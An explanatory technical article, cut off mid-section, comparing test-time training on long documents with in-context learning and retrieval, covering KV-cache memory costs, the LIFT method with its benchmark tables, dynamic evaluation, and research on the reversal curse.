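# Test-time training on long inputs compared with in-context learning and retrieval

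## How a model uses a long input, and what changing its weights means

Test-time training adapts a language model to a particular text by running a little more training on that text at the moment of use. Two other ways of using a model on a contract, a codebase or a year of messages are far more common. The user can put the whole text in the model's input, or a search program can select the passages that look relevant and supply only those. Both leave the model unchanged, whereas test-time training changes the model itself, or a small trained memory attached to it, to store part of the text's content in the numbers that determine the model's output.

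Ouyang, Cai and Hu (2026), in *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction*, trace test-time training to work by Sun and colleagues in 2020. They trace the older idea of fast weights, which a network rewrites for each input while its other weights stay fixed, to Schmidhuber in 1992. The argument for using test-time training on long texts is that an ordinary model needs a lot of resources to process a long input and still fails to use much of it.

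### Tokens, weights and a training step

A language model handles text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. According to Google's *Understand and count tokens*, a token is about four characters, and 100 tokens make about 60 to 80 English words. A document of 100,000 tokens is therefore about as long as a novel. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. To write an answer, the software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the input, and runs the model again.

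The weights are the numbers by which the layers multiply their inputs. Training sets them with the next-token loss, a penalty for giving low probability to the token that actually follows:

L = −log p(next token | all tokens before it)

If the model gave the right token a probability of one half, the loss is about 0.7; if it gave one in a hundred, the loss is about 4.6. A gradient step then works out, for every weight, in which direction a small change would lower the loss, and moves all the weights a little in that direction:

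W ← W − η ∇L

Here ∇L is the list of those slopes, and η, the step size, is a small number the developer chooses. Developers repeat this update over trillions of tokens and then freeze the weights.

Ouyang and colleagues point out that any prompt contains the same training signal, because every token except the last has a known successor. A gradient step on a user's document is arithmetically the same operation as one in the original training. But one document is tiny beside a training corpus, and people usually want the model to answer questions about the document rather than continue it.

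### Attention and what it keeps in memory

Attention is the part of each layer that moves information between tokens. For every token the layer computes three vectors by multiplying the token's current vector by three weight matrices: a query q, a key k and a value v. To update token i, the layer compares its query with the key of every token j up to and including i, turns the scores into shares that sum to one, and takes the average of the values in those shares:

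score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

share(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / Σₘ exp(score(i, m))

output(i) = Σⱼ share(i, j) vⱼ

The d in the first line is the length of the key vectors. A word on page 300 can draw on a definition on page 2 if its query matches the definition's key well enough. Each layer has several heads that make such comparisons in parallel. It then applies a multilayer perceptron (MLP) to each token's vector separately.

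Later text never changes the keys and values of earlier tokens, so the software computes them once and stores them in the KV cache. *Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) describes generation as two phases: prefill, in which the model processes the whole prompt and fills the cache, and decoding, in which it writes the answer token by token and adds each new token's keys and values. A stored cache can serve a second question about the same text without a second prefill, which makes reused input cheaper. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists 8 dollars per million input tokens for that model, and 20 cents per million for tokens that come from a stored cache.

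The cache for a long input can take more memory than the model's weights. Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, for example, accepts 131,072 tokens in its 3.1 release. It has 32 layers, and each layer stores 1,024 key numbers and 1,024 value numbers for every token. At 2 bytes a number, that makes 4 KiB per layer and 128 KiB per token, so the cache for a full window takes 16 GiB, slightly more than the weights at the same precision. The text itself takes about half a mebibyte at four characters a token. The cache would be four times as large if groups of query heads didn't share keys and values.

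For whoever runs the model, this mostly means fewer users per machine. An Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip with 80 GB of memory, has room for the 8-billion-weight model and three full caches. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that peak throughput on one H100 fell 77-fold when the context grew from 1,000 to 120,000 tokens. Sliding-window attention, which uses only the most recent tokens, keeps the computation per token constant, but the model can no longer access anything older than the window.

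When a model works from a document in its prompt, it is doing in-context learning. It uses information from the input through attention, and its weights don't change. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (Bansal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends the term to task examples and instructions as well as relevant passages. Much of the appeal of in-context learning is this breadth, because the model can use the same mechanism to summarize a document, do a calculation or find one date, with no preparation.

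Retrieval reduces the amount of text instead. A search program splits a collection into passages, scores each one against the question, by shared words or by the similarity of vectors that stand for their meaning, and puts the best few into the prompt. The cache then holds a few thousand tokens however large the collection is. In exchange, the answer depends on the search. A passage that the search misses might as well not exist, and a question about the drift of a whole book has no single passage to find. (Some benchmarks also use the word "retrieval" for finding a fact within the prompt. That ability is recall, a matter of attention, with no search program involved.)

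### What a small weight change takes up

Most methods that change weights at the time of use change only a few of them, and the commonest device is the LoRA adapter (the letters stand for low-rank adaptation). It leaves a weight matrix W frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W' = W + BA

Suppose W is the MLP matrix in Llama 3 that turns a vector of 14,336 numbers into one of 4,096. W holds about 59 million numbers. With rank 8, A has 8 rows and 14,336 columns, and B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns. For an input z, the new output is Wz + B(Az). A reduces z to eight numbers, and B turns these into a correction of 4,096 numbers. Gradient steps change only A and B.

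Together the two matrices hold 8 × (4,096 + 14,336) = 147,456 numbers. One such adapter in each of the 32 layers comes to 4.7 million numbers, or 9 MiB at 2 bytes each. The KV cache passes that size after 72 tokens, roughly a short paragraph, and at a full window it is about 1,800 times as large. The adapter stays at 9 MiB regardless of the document's length.

The comparison makes the adapter look better than it should in one respect. A single pass over the text produces a cache with a separate record of each token, whereas an adapter contains nothing about the text until training adds it. The adapter probably has enough capacity, since 9 MiB is about eighteen times the size of the raw text of a full window. The harder question is whether training can store the content in a form the model can use when a question is worded very differently from the document.

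### Text that fits and still goes unused

Many long documents now fit in a model's context window, so lack of space is often no longer a reason to store them elsewhere. Several models have windows of about a million tokens, somewhat more than the length of *War and Peace*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for that model, of which at most 922,000 can be input. LLM Reference's *Claude Fable Models by Anthropic* lists 1 million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2. Yang Liang's *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 上线，输出词元上限 100 万个* (2026) reports 1,048,576 tokens for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, shared among input, reasoning and output.

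A model may use a long input poorly even when it fits in the context window. Anthropic warns on its developer page *Context windows* that accuracy and recall decline as tokens accumulate, an effect it calls context rot. The best-known early evidence is *Lost in the Middle* (2024), in which Nelson Liu and colleagues moved the relevant passage around within a long prompt. According to the summary in *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026), accuracy followed a U-shape in all six model families they tested. It was highest when the passage was near the beginning or end of the prompt, and more than 30% lower when it was in the middle.

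Those models are now several generations old, but newer ones show the same pattern. *General Decision Models* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, a model that chooses among a fixed set of answers, all made least use of evidence near the middle of the prompt. Jev's accuracy fell to 80.4% there, even though the prompts were only 4,000 to 16,000 tokens long. Performance also falls as inputs get longer. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), 26 models answered questions about documents with 32,000 and then 128,000 tokens of context. Every model did worse with the longer context, by a median of 10.4 percentage points. Most also invented answers more often when asked about things the documents never mention. Llama 3.3 70B did so 42% of the time with the shorter context and 54% with the longer one.

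*ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on inputs of 8,000 to 1 million tokens. On average, a model's overall score was 24.3% lower across the whole range than across lengths up to 128,000 tokens. Part of that drop comes from truncation, because some of the models have shorter context windows and the testers cut the middle out of any input that didn't fit. Claude Opus 4.6, which accepts a million tokens, lost only 8.5%.

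One cause is that attention shares must sum to one, so as near-matches accumulate, the relevant token's share can shrink. Bansal and colleagues call this score dilution. More memory does not fix it, because the evidence is already in the cache.

### Exact recall and wider use of a text

The standard test of how well a model uses a long context is the needle-in-a-haystack test. The tester hides one short fact in a long run of irrelevant text and asks the model to repeat it, then varies the length of the text and the position of the fact. The fact has to be arbitrary, or the model could produce it from its weights. Because the fact stays the same while the text grows, any loss of accuracy is due to the length. Bansal and colleagues built a more realistic version that hides a one-line bug in up to 10,000 lines of code. The accuracy of the small Qwen3-4B model fell sharply as the code grew.

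Strong models now do so well on simple recall tests that the tests no longer separate them. In *LEAPS*, Yen, Mani and colleagues (2026) gave frontier models prompts of 512,000 tokens and found recall close to its ceiling. They then set tasks whose answers do not appear in the text. One describes 100 tables, each with five cups and three balls, followed by a very long series of swaps, and asks where the balls on one table ended up. Another supplies a chess player's past games and asks for that player's next move in a new position. On the cup task and two similar ones, the frontier models often did no better than naive guessing strategies. Across the benchmark, some models' scores fell by as much as 80% between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens. Yen, Mani and colleagues told the models not to solve the tracking tasks by writing code, so an agent with tools might do much better. The newest model they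 tested was also a generation behind GPT-6 Astra.

The chess result bears most directly on test-time training. More games should make a player easier to predict, yet scores on tasks of this kind rose at moderate lengths, if at all, and then declined. Gradient descent extracts patterns from many examples, so a few training steps look promising here. Yen and colleagues did not try any, however, so their result is only a reason to run the experiment.

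Recall is not entirely solved either. On the recall test in *ATLAS*, which uses eight related needles instead of one, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 84.96 across lengths up to 128,000 tokens and 49.67 across lengths up to a million. The two benchmarks most likely differ because finding the right needle among eight similar ones is much harder than finding a single needle. The same model still scored 98.32 on a test of learning from labelled examples, so a single figure for "long-context ability" can hide large differences between tasks.

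Exact recall is a hard test for methods that change weights. The cache keeps a separate entry for an account number on page 212, while a gradient step spreads what it learns from that page over weights that every other token also uses. Eyuboglu and colleagues noted in 2025 that architectures which compress a text into a constant-size memory, with updates resembling gradient descent, did not match attention on recall-heavy tasks. A method can do well on summaries and questions of general understanding and still fail to recall the account number, so the two kinds of results need to be reported separately.

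### The choices that separate the methods

A test-time training method has to choose which parameters to train. Options include an adapter on the MLPs, the MLP matrices themselves, and the query matrices alone. A method can also leave the model's weights unchanged and train a short set of key and value vectors that replaces the document's cache. The choice affects both capacity and the amount of computation. If training changes the matrices that produce keys and values, the stored cache no longer matches the model, and the software has to process the whole text again.

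The training objective matters at least as much. Next-token loss requires only the document, but it trains the model to continue the text, and a model that can recite a contract may still answer questions about it badly. Some methods therefore generate questions and answers from the document and train on those. Others use context distillation, which trains the model without the text to give the same output probabilities as the model with the text in its prompt. A third group computes a target inside each layer, without calculating the full loss when the model is used.

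Training all the weights takes a lot of computation. Bansal and colleagues calculate that a single step over a whole text takes about as much as generating 1.2 tokens for every token of the text, or 120,000 tokens for a document of 100,000. That is easier to justify for a manual that thousands of people will consult than for a letter that one person asks about once. A method can also move the work to an earlier stage, either by training a separate network to produce the adapter in one pass or by meta-learning, which prepares the model to learn well from what it reads later.

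Finally, methods differ in whether the text stays available after the weights change. Ouyang and colleagues keep the prompt's cache while the model answers and restore the original weights after each test item. The weight change then only has to help the model use text that is still available, and it saves no memory. Discarding the text reduces memory from 16 GiB to a few megabytes, but the model then loses any clause that the training failed to capture, unless retrieval brings it back.

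## LIFT: fine-tuning a model on the document itself

Long Input Fine-Tuning, or LIFT, is about the most literal form of test-time training on a document. It trains a model on the text in the ordinary way, then asks the updated model questions. The idea goes back to work on speech recognition. In *Recurrent neural network based language model*, Mikolov, Karafiát and colleagues (2010) pointed out that a model with frozen weights keeps giving an unfamiliar name the same tiny probability, however often the name appears. They let their network continue training while it processed the test data, and called the result a dynamic model.

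### Dynamic evaluation

Such models are usually measured by perplexity, the exponential of the average next-token loss. A perplexity of 100 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely words. On newspaper text, continued training lowered the perplexity of three combined networks from 151 to 128. In speech recognition, with a conventional language model added, it lowered the word error rate from 11.0% to 10.7% on one test set but raised it from 15.5% to 16.3% on another. Mikolov and colleagues attributed the increase to the second set's sentences not being consecutive, which meant the weights were adapting to text unrelated to the next sentence.

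Krause, Kahembwe and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Evaluation of Neural Sequence Models*, turned this side experiment into a method. The model reads a short segment (five words, or 20 characters for models that work by character), predicts it, and only then takes a gradient step on it:

Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ − η ∇L(sᵢ) + λ (W₀ − Wᵢ₋₁)

Here sᵢ is the i-th segment and W₀ the weights from the original training. The last term pulls the weights back towards W₀ at a rate λ, so the influence of older text fades. The model predicts each segment before training on it, so it is never scored on text it has already seen.

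The gains were large for the recurrent networks of the time. On WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, perplexity fell from 103.4 to 59.8 for a standard network and from 66.1 to 44.3 for the strongest one. Krause and colleagues also took a character model trained on Wikipedia text with very little Spanish in it and ran it over Spanish proceedings of the European Parliament. Within a few hundred characters, the updated model was predicting the text better than the frozen one, and its lead kept growing. After 10,000 characters, they had both models continue the text. The frozen model soon switched to English, while the updated one produced something that looked like Spanish, though many of the words were invented. The updated model had learned what Spanish looks like, which is well short of learning what the speeches were about.

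Transformers gained less from the method than recurrent networks had. *Dynamic Evaluation of Transformer Language Models* (Krause, Kahembwe and colleagues, 2019) applied it to Transformer-XL and reduced perplexity on the larger WikiText-103 set from 18.1 to 16.4. On a character-level benchmark, the loss fell from 0.993 to 0.940 bits per character, an improvement of about 5%, compared with 13% for an earlier recurrent network. Attention over the preceding 3,800 characters presumably already provided part of the benefit. But the updates still helped, so gradient steps and attention seem to exploit somewhat different regularities.

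### Training on one document

Dynamic evaluation improves the prediction of a text. *LIFT* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2024) aims to let a model answer questions about a text, particularly one too long for its context window. The main test model, the original Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, takes only about 8,000 tokens.

LIFT first cuts the document into segments of 2,048 tokens, each starting 768 tokens after the one before, so neighbouring segments share 1,280 tokens. The overlap is meant to preserve order, since a model that has learned to produce the end of one segment has also learned the beginning of the next. Without it, the training data would not show which segment follows which. Training on segments also keeps the amount of computation proportional to the document's length, because no token attends to more than 2,047 others. The overlap does add repetition, so a document of 100,000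 tokens becomes 129 segments totalling about 264,000 tokens.

The model then trains on the segments with the usual next-token loss. Mao and colleagues worried that this might teach a model to recite without being able to reason about what it recites, and might also wear away its ability to follow instructions. They therefore allowed for a second term, a loss on question-answer pairs that a language model writes from short extracts of the document:

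L = −Σₖ log P(segment k) − γ Σⱼ log P(answer j | question j)

The factor γ sets the weight of the questions. In the 2024 experiments the questions made almost no difference, perhaps because there were too few of them, and the main results do not include them.

When answering, the trained model can receive the question alone or the question with as much of the document as fits in its context window. Mao and colleagues fill the window with the beginning and end of the document and leave out the middle.

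### The Gated Memory adapter

The 2024 version updated every weight in the model. For an 8-billion-weight model, that means a separate copy of about 15 GiB for each document, nearly as much as the KV cache of a full 131,072-token window. *LIFT* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the full update with an adapter called Gated Memory, whose design follows from the attention formula.

Suppose the whole document stood in the prompt ahead of the question. The attention output for a token of the question would be an average over document tokens and question tokens together. One can always split such an average in two. If G is the total share of attention that falls on the document, the output equals G times the average over the document alone, plus (1 − G) times the average over the rest. Gated Memory keeps the second average, which the frozen model can compute from what is actually in the prompt,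 and trains two small networks to stand in for the parts that need the document:

output = g(q) · m(q) + (1 − g(q)) · attention over the prompt

For each attention head, m takes the query vector q and returns a vector that estimates what attention would have read from the document. The gate g returns a single number that sets how much of this estimate to use. If g is zero, the model behaves like the original. The gate is an approximation because the true G also depends on how well the query matches the tokens in the prompt, while g takes only the query as input. Training does not use target values for g and m, since computing them would require processing the full document. Both start from random values and are trained on the segment and question losses.

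The 2025 version also changed the format of the training examples. Each example now gives the model some sentences from the beginning and end of the document and an instruction to recite, followed by the segment as the target. Earlier examples contained only the segment. The new format makes training more like the test, where part of the document is also in the context window. Both changes improved results on LooGLE, a benchmark of questions about long documents. On short-dependency questions, whose evidence is in one place, Gated Memory scored 47.51 against 42.03 for PiSSA, a relative of LoRA, and the new format accounted for about 3.5 points. On long-dependency questions, which need evidence from several places, the format added 2.9 points and the adapter only 0.9.

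### Scores with the prompt, the training, or both

The 2024 version has the cleanest comparison, because Mao and colleagues ran all three conditions on both Llama 3 and GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that has a 16,000-token window and that customers can fine-tune. "Prompt" below means the original model with the truncated document, "training" means the fine-tuned model with no document in the window, and "both" means the fine-tuned model with the truncated document. The LooGLE scores are the percentage of answers GPT-4 judged correct. The other five tasks come from LongBench, and most of their scores measure word overlap with a reference answer.

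| Task | Llama 3: prompt | Llama 3: training | Llama 3: both | GPT-3.5: prompt | GPT-3.5: training | GPT-3.5: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LooGLE, long-dependency | 30.88 | 27.34 | 33.42 | 44.82 | 35.22 | 45.76 |
| LooGLE, short-dependency | 44.23 | 35.83 | 50.44 | 66.82 | 33.98 | 69.66 |
| MuSiQue (multi-step questions) | 15.61 | 5.21 | 10.99 | 26.33 | 13.58 | 27.20 |
| NarrativeQA (stories) | 20.73 | 5.55 | 25.84 | 25.67 | 11.95 | 26.53 |
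| QMSum (meeting summaries) | 21.28 | 14.00 | 22.96 | 22.09 | 18.76 | 22.23 |
| GovReport (report summaries) | 29.39 | 12.50 | 31.26 | 25.30 | 8.90 | 25.01 |
| Passage retrieval | 61.11 | 9.03 | 41.67 | 79.17 | 6.25 | 79.17 |

Training alone scored lower than the truncated prompt in every row, often by a wide margin. Combining training with the prompt usually helped a little, and it helped Llama 3 more than GPT-3.5, whose prompt already held more of each document. But Llama 3's score fell nearly 20 points on passage retrieval, where the model must identify which numbered passage a summary describes.

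The 2025 version reports results only for the prompt alone and for the prompt combined with fine-tuning. With fine-tuning added, Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion weights and an 8,000-token window, rose from 37.37 to 50.33 on short-dependency questions and from 29.79 to 31.24 on long-dependency ones, but fell from 40.00 to 30.23 on putting events in order. Llama 3 now gained on passage retrieval, from 58.33 to 62.50, after training on 60 questions built the same way as the test. On MuSiQue it still fell, from 26.89 to 21.19. For LongBench, Mao and colleagues also chose the learning rate, the number of passes and the number of questions separately for each task, which somebody with one new document can't do.

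The 2025 version's main result is that LIFT nearly doubled Llama 3's score on long-dependency questions, from 15.44 to 29.97. But the same model with a truncated prompt of almost the same length had scored 30.88 on the same questions two months earlier, so most of the doubling comes from a drop in the baseline. A change in prompts or grading could explain the drop. The 2.5-point gain in the 2024 table looks like the safer estimate.

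### Why a single detail gets lost

For the needle-in-a-haystack test, Mao and colleagues switched to Llama 3.1, whose longer context window could hold the whole text, and tested lengths up to 100,000 tokens. With the full text in the prompt, the model was almost perfect. Adding LIFT made it slightly worse, with no clear pattern. They say that training without the text in the prompt is insufficient for this kind of task.

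The loss function largely explains why. A ten-token account number is one ten-thousandth of a 100,000-token document. LIFT adds up the gradients from all the segments before it changes the weights, so each pass over the document makes about one update. A character's name or a recurring technical term adds hundreds of similar gradients to that sum, and the model learns it quickly. The account number contributes only through the two or three segments that contain it, so its share of the sum is tiny. The model therefore learns vocabulary, style and topic first, much as in the Spanish experiment.

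More passes would eventually store the number in the weights, but by then the model would be close to reciting the whole document, and Mao and colleagues found that its other abilities degrade as it approaches that point. They therefore end training before then, and they attribute Llama 3's poor memory of details on MuSiQue to stopping early. Even when training has stored a number, the model recalls it most readily after the words that preceded it in the document, because the training data contained no other cue. A user's question rarely repeats those words. Attention over the cached text doesn't depend on them, and it avoids the trade-off between remembering details and keeping the model's other abilities.

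### Time and memory for one document

LIFT needs little memory when it answers because it never holds a cache longer than the short window. On an 80 GB GPU, the full-prompt method ran out of memory above 90,000 tokens, while LIFT had no such limit. This comparison overstates LIFT's advantage, because an 8-billion-parameter Llama needs only about 11 GiB of cache for 90,000 tokens. Something else in the software must have filled most of the GPU's memory, and a well-built server would handle much longer prompts.

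Time is the larger problem. The 2025 recipe for LooGLE makes eight passes over the segments with Gated Memory. For a 100,000-token document, that means training on at least 2.1 million tokens, each with a forward and a backward computation, while reading the document once takes only forward computation on 100,000 tokens. LIFT becomes faster than the full prompt on long enough documents because the computation for attention over the full text grows with the square of its length. In the 2024 measurements, this happened somewhere above 200,000 tokens. In 2025, on a single processor with a PiSSA adapter, it happened above 800,000 tokens, and Gated Memory was slower still. Over the whole set of long-dependency questions, Llama 3 used 3 GPU-hours with truncated prompts and 33 with Gated Memory.

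These figures improve as more questions are asked about the same document, because the model trains on it only once. But a stored KV cache can also be reused across questions, and creating it takes a single pass over the document.

### Stored content or a longer window

In most of these experiments the baseline model could not see the middle of the document. So a gain could mean that the weights hold useful content, or merely that something is better than nothing when the text is missing. The 2025 version includes a breakdown that helps to separate the two. Mao and colleagues split the short-dependency questions by whether the evidence had survived the truncation:

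| Llama 3 with | All questions | Evidence in the prompt | Evidence cut out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated prompt alone | 44.49 | 76.74 | 29.04 |
| LIFT with PiSSA | 42.03 | 62.03 | 32.45 |
| LIFT with Gated Memory | 47.51 | 71.20 | 36.16 |

On questions whose evidence was missing from the prompt, the score rose by 7.1 points. This can only have come from the training, so the weights do hold some of the document's content. But the original model scored nearly 48 points higher when the evidence was in the prompt than when it wasn't, and training recovered about 15% of that gap. Training also lowered the score by 5.5 points on questions the model could already answer from the prompt. The score rose overall because the window was short. Judging by the scores, only about a third of the questions had their evidence in the prompt. A longer window would raise that share, and on these figures the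 gains and losses would cancel out when it reached about 56%.

An experiment in the 2024 version supports the same conclusion. Mao and colleagues added the relevant passages, which LooGLE supplies for each question, to Llama 3's prompt, as a perfect search program would. This raised the score on long-dependency questions from 30.88 to 53.77 without any training, and adding LIFT raised it to 55.13. Training clearly improved on the passages alone in only one task, putting events in order, where the score rose from 42.33 to 49.30. That fits the purpose of the overlapping segments, and a few isolated passages also convey the order of events poorly.

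The strongest evidence that fine-tuning can store a document's content in the weights comes from a later revision of LIFT, which drops training on the raw text. It trains only on questions and answers, up to ten for every sentence of the document, and then answers without the document in the prompt. Llama 3 scored 52.69 on short-dependency questions this way and 27.25 on long-dependency ones, against 44.49 and 15.44 with the truncated prompt, which is a low baseline. Adding the raw segments back to the training data changed the two scores by +1.4 and −0.6 points. The training material had limited the earlier versions, at least in part.

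None of this shows whether training helps a model that already has the whole text in its prompt. Two papers study that case. *EASE-TTT* (2026) ranks chunks of the document by their relevance to the question, trains on the best ones, and keeps the full text in the prompt for the answer. *Self-Guided Test-Time Training for Long-Context LLMs* (2026) has the model pick out the relevant spans before training, because spans sampled at random from a long document are mostly irrelevant to the question. It reports consistent gains over other forms of test-time training, again with the full text in the prompt, so the gains cannot come from supplying text that the model lacked. But the choice of spans depends on the question, so a second question about the same document requires a new round of training.

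## What models learn from training on facts and from reading them

LIFT was tested on real documents, so its scores reflect more than what the model learned by training on them. A model may already know a novel's plot, guess an answer from the wording of the question, or find half the evidence in its truncated prompt. To test whether training on a text gives a model the same abilities as reading it, researchers therefore invent facts that no model can have seen before. They put the same facts in the prompt in one condition and in the training data in the other, then ask for things the text implies but doesn't state in those words.

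Most of these experiments use ordinary fine-tuning on many short documents rather than a few training steps on one long document. But ordinary fine-tuning uses the same kind of loss and update as LIFT, so what goes wrong in one will probably go wrong in the other.

### One fact in two directions

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Thirty facts appeared in thirty paraphrases each, always with the name first. When a new question gave the name, the largest GPT-3 reproduced the description word for word 50% of the time. When the question gave the description, the model produced the right name 0% of the time. Thirty other facts appeared with the description first. For these, the model produced the right name from the description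 96.7% of the time, but the right description from the name only 0.1% of the time.

This failure is called the reversal curse. Berglund and colleagues tried several ways to remove it, and none worked. They added a third set of facts in both orders, so that the model could learn that such sentences can be reversed. They also enlarged the data set to 40,000 documents, varied the training settings and switched to a Llama model. Strict marking does not explain the zero score either. In eleven of twelve training runs, the model gave a random name from the data a slightly higher probability than the correct name, though the difference was never statistically significant.

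The next-token loss makes the failure less mysterious. For a name n followed by a description d, training lowers

L = −log P(n) − log P(d | n)

For a name n and a description d, Bayes' rule gives P(n | d) = P(d | n) P(n) / P(d), so someone applying the rule would revise P(n | d) after revising P(d | n). A transformer computes P(n | d) in a separate pass with the description as input, rather than from those other quantities, and the training loss doesn't include that pass. Training changes what the model writes after "Daphne Barrington is", and any change in what it writes after "The director of 'A Journey Through Time' is" would be a side effect.

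When a sentence in the prompt links a name to a description, it hardly matters whether the question gives the name and asks for the description or the reverse. The description's tokens come after the name, so the vectors the model stores for them can include information about whom they describe. When a question repeats the description, the model matches it to those tokens and retrieves the name. Berglund and colleagues tested GPT-3 models of four sizes by putting each fact in the prompt in one order and asking for it in the other. The three larger models scored 100% in both directions. The smallest, with 350 million weights, scored 100% in one direction and 96.67% in the other.

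That comparison favors prompting, because each prompt held only the relevant fact and three demonstrations of the task, while the fine-tuned model had to find one fact among ninety. The reversal curse also seems to affect real-world knowledge. GPT-4 could name a famous person's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it could name the famous child only 33% of the time. Berglund and colleagues treat this result as tentative because they couldn't see GPT-4's training data.

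### The same facts in the prompt and in training

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, made the comparison fairer. They fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on a whole data set for 200 to 1,000 steps, and compared this with putting the whole data set in the prompt, except that for the largest data sets they included only an eighth of the documents. They did this partly because the documents overlap and partly because longer prompts caused interference. They scored both conditions by comparing the probabilities the model gave to several possible answers, without showing it the options.

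The experiments used four sets of facts. The first was the celebrity data from the reversal curse experiments. The second had a hundred comparisons between made-up things, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and tested whether the model would say that glon are less dangerous than femp. The third had 69 pairs of premises (all glon are yomp, all troff are glon) and tested the conclusion that all troff are yomp. The fourth and richest set took a real hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects, with their properties, and replaced every noun, verb and adjective with a nonsense word, so that a model could not answer from what it already knew. These facts went into 2,200 short encyclopedia-style articles. The untrained model scored about as well as guessing on the celebrity facts and on the pairs of premises.

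On the reversed celebrity facts, the model was nearly perfect with the data in the prompt and close to 0% after fine-tuning. Guessing among the four candidate names would have scored 25%. Half of the celebrities also appeared in training with the description first, so the model had practised writing only those names after a description. It did worse than guessing because it preferred those names whatever the question, and they were always wrong.

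The gap was smaller for the made-up comparisons. Lampinen and colleagues suspected that nonsense words make a long prompt harder to use, so they tested this by replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense. Accuracy with the full data in the prompt dropped significantly. This weakness of in-context learning could matter for a document full of part numbers or internal code names.

Fine-tuned models did draw some of the conclusions from pairs of premises. A model trained on "all X are Y" and "all Y are Z" may write "all X are Z" only because it has learned to associate the words. That shortcut fails for most forms of syllogism, such as those with "some" in place of "all", and on those forms models did much better with the premises in the prompt.

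On the encyclopedia-style data, models did somewhat better with the text in the prompt than after fine-tuning on it, even on reworded versions of the training sentences, and much better on reversals and on conclusions from two facts. In the hardest test, the text gave only the parent of a category (for example, that a new animal is a kind of bird), and models had to answer questions about everything that follows from it. Both methods did poorly there, and the prompt had almost no advantage.

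Fine-tuning alone also scored above chance on reversals in this data set, unlike on the celebrity facts. Lampinen and colleagues attribute this to the surrounding text. If a model trains on "birds include eagles", other sentences, such as one saying that eagles have wings, support the reverse statement that eagles are a type of bird, so the model doesn't need to reverse the original sentence. Real documents are more like this data set than like a list of unrelated celebrities, and a report usually mentions its main facts several times in different orders. The 0% result is therefore a worst case that applies most directly to a detail a document states once, in one direction, with no other text supporting it.

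The advantage of putting the data in the prompt also depends on the model. Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, a smaller version, did worse on some tests, including the syllogisms, when it read the data in the prompt than after plain fine-tuning. Lampinen and colleagues tested only Gemini models, although the reversal curse also appears in GPT-3, Llama and others.

### Why the reverse direction fails

Berglund and colleagues guessed that a gradient step on "A is B" changes the model's representation of A to include information about B but leaves its representation of B unchanged. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) also attributes the curse partly to the training objective. Later work examines separately whether the weights store the fact and whether a given question can elicit it.

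Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, showed that models have often learned a fact even when they can't recall it in reverse. They fine-tuned six chat models, with 7 to 13 billion weights, on the invented celebrities. On facts that put the name first in training, the models scored between 0.3 and 3.9 out of 100 when given the description and asked for the name. When the same questions came with four names to choose from, the models picked the right one 65% to 78% of the time. With a name in the prompt, a model can recall that person's description in the direction it learned and check whether it fits.

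When the training facts put the description first instead, the models could supply the name when asked directly, scoring 85 to 94. On questions with four options, they scored only 22% to 31%, about the same as guessing. Lin and colleagues concluded that the models start recalling from names whenever a question contains any, which works only if the fact was stored with the name first. When they asked the models to write down a relevant fact before answering, the fact began with a name in at least 70% of cases, regardless of the order used in the training text.

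The transformer architecture doesn't rule out reversal either. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (Wang and Sun, 2025) describes standard transformers trained from scratch on facts in which each person and each relation was a single symbol with its own vector. The models saw some facts in both directions and others in only one, and had to supply the missing direction. They scored between 0.81 and 0.98 on a measure that gives 1 when the correct answer ranks first and one half when it ranks second.

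What breaks this in ordinary text, according to Wang and Sun, is that people have names made of several tokens. The model assembles a representation of Mary Stone in its lower layers when it reads her name, and another in its upper layers when it is about to write her name. Nothing forces the two to agree, so "Tom's wife is Mary" and "Mary's husband is Tom" don't become one piece of knowledge. They also identify interference between people with similar names. Let a and b be the vectors for two people, and α and β the activations in the MLP that produce them. If one training step involves both people, the vector for the first changes by

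Δa = −η ‖α‖² ∂L/∂a − η (α · β) ∂L/∂b

The first term is the intended correction. The second comes from the other person's loss and grows with the overlap between the two sets of activations. A shared surname is enough to create some overlap, and two account numbers that differ by one digit would probably interfere in the same way.

*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a simple partial fix. Adding sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training data let a one-billion-parameter model answer half of the reversed questions correctly, compared with almost none without them. This fits the explanation that the model represents a name differently when reading it and when writing it, since the added sentences make it do both with the same name. The model would still score much higher with the same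 facts in its prompt.

The most recent work puts more emphasis on retrieval as the problem. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) argues that the kinds of request a model saw earlier in training affect how it can later retrieve a new fact, through an internal state that the context sets up. Changing that state while the model trains on the fact changes which questions can retrieve it.

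### Training on what the model infers from the text

Since the model can draw the right conclusions when the facts are in its prompt, Lampinen and colleagues had it write those conclusions down and added them to the training data. They used two kinds of prompt. In the local prompt, they gave the model one sentence at a time, with examples of rewordings and reversals, and asked for everything that follows from that sentence. From "trillips are taller than zax", the model would produce "zax are shorter than trillips". In the global prompt, they gave it the entire data set, picked out one document and asked for everything that follows from that document when combined with the others.

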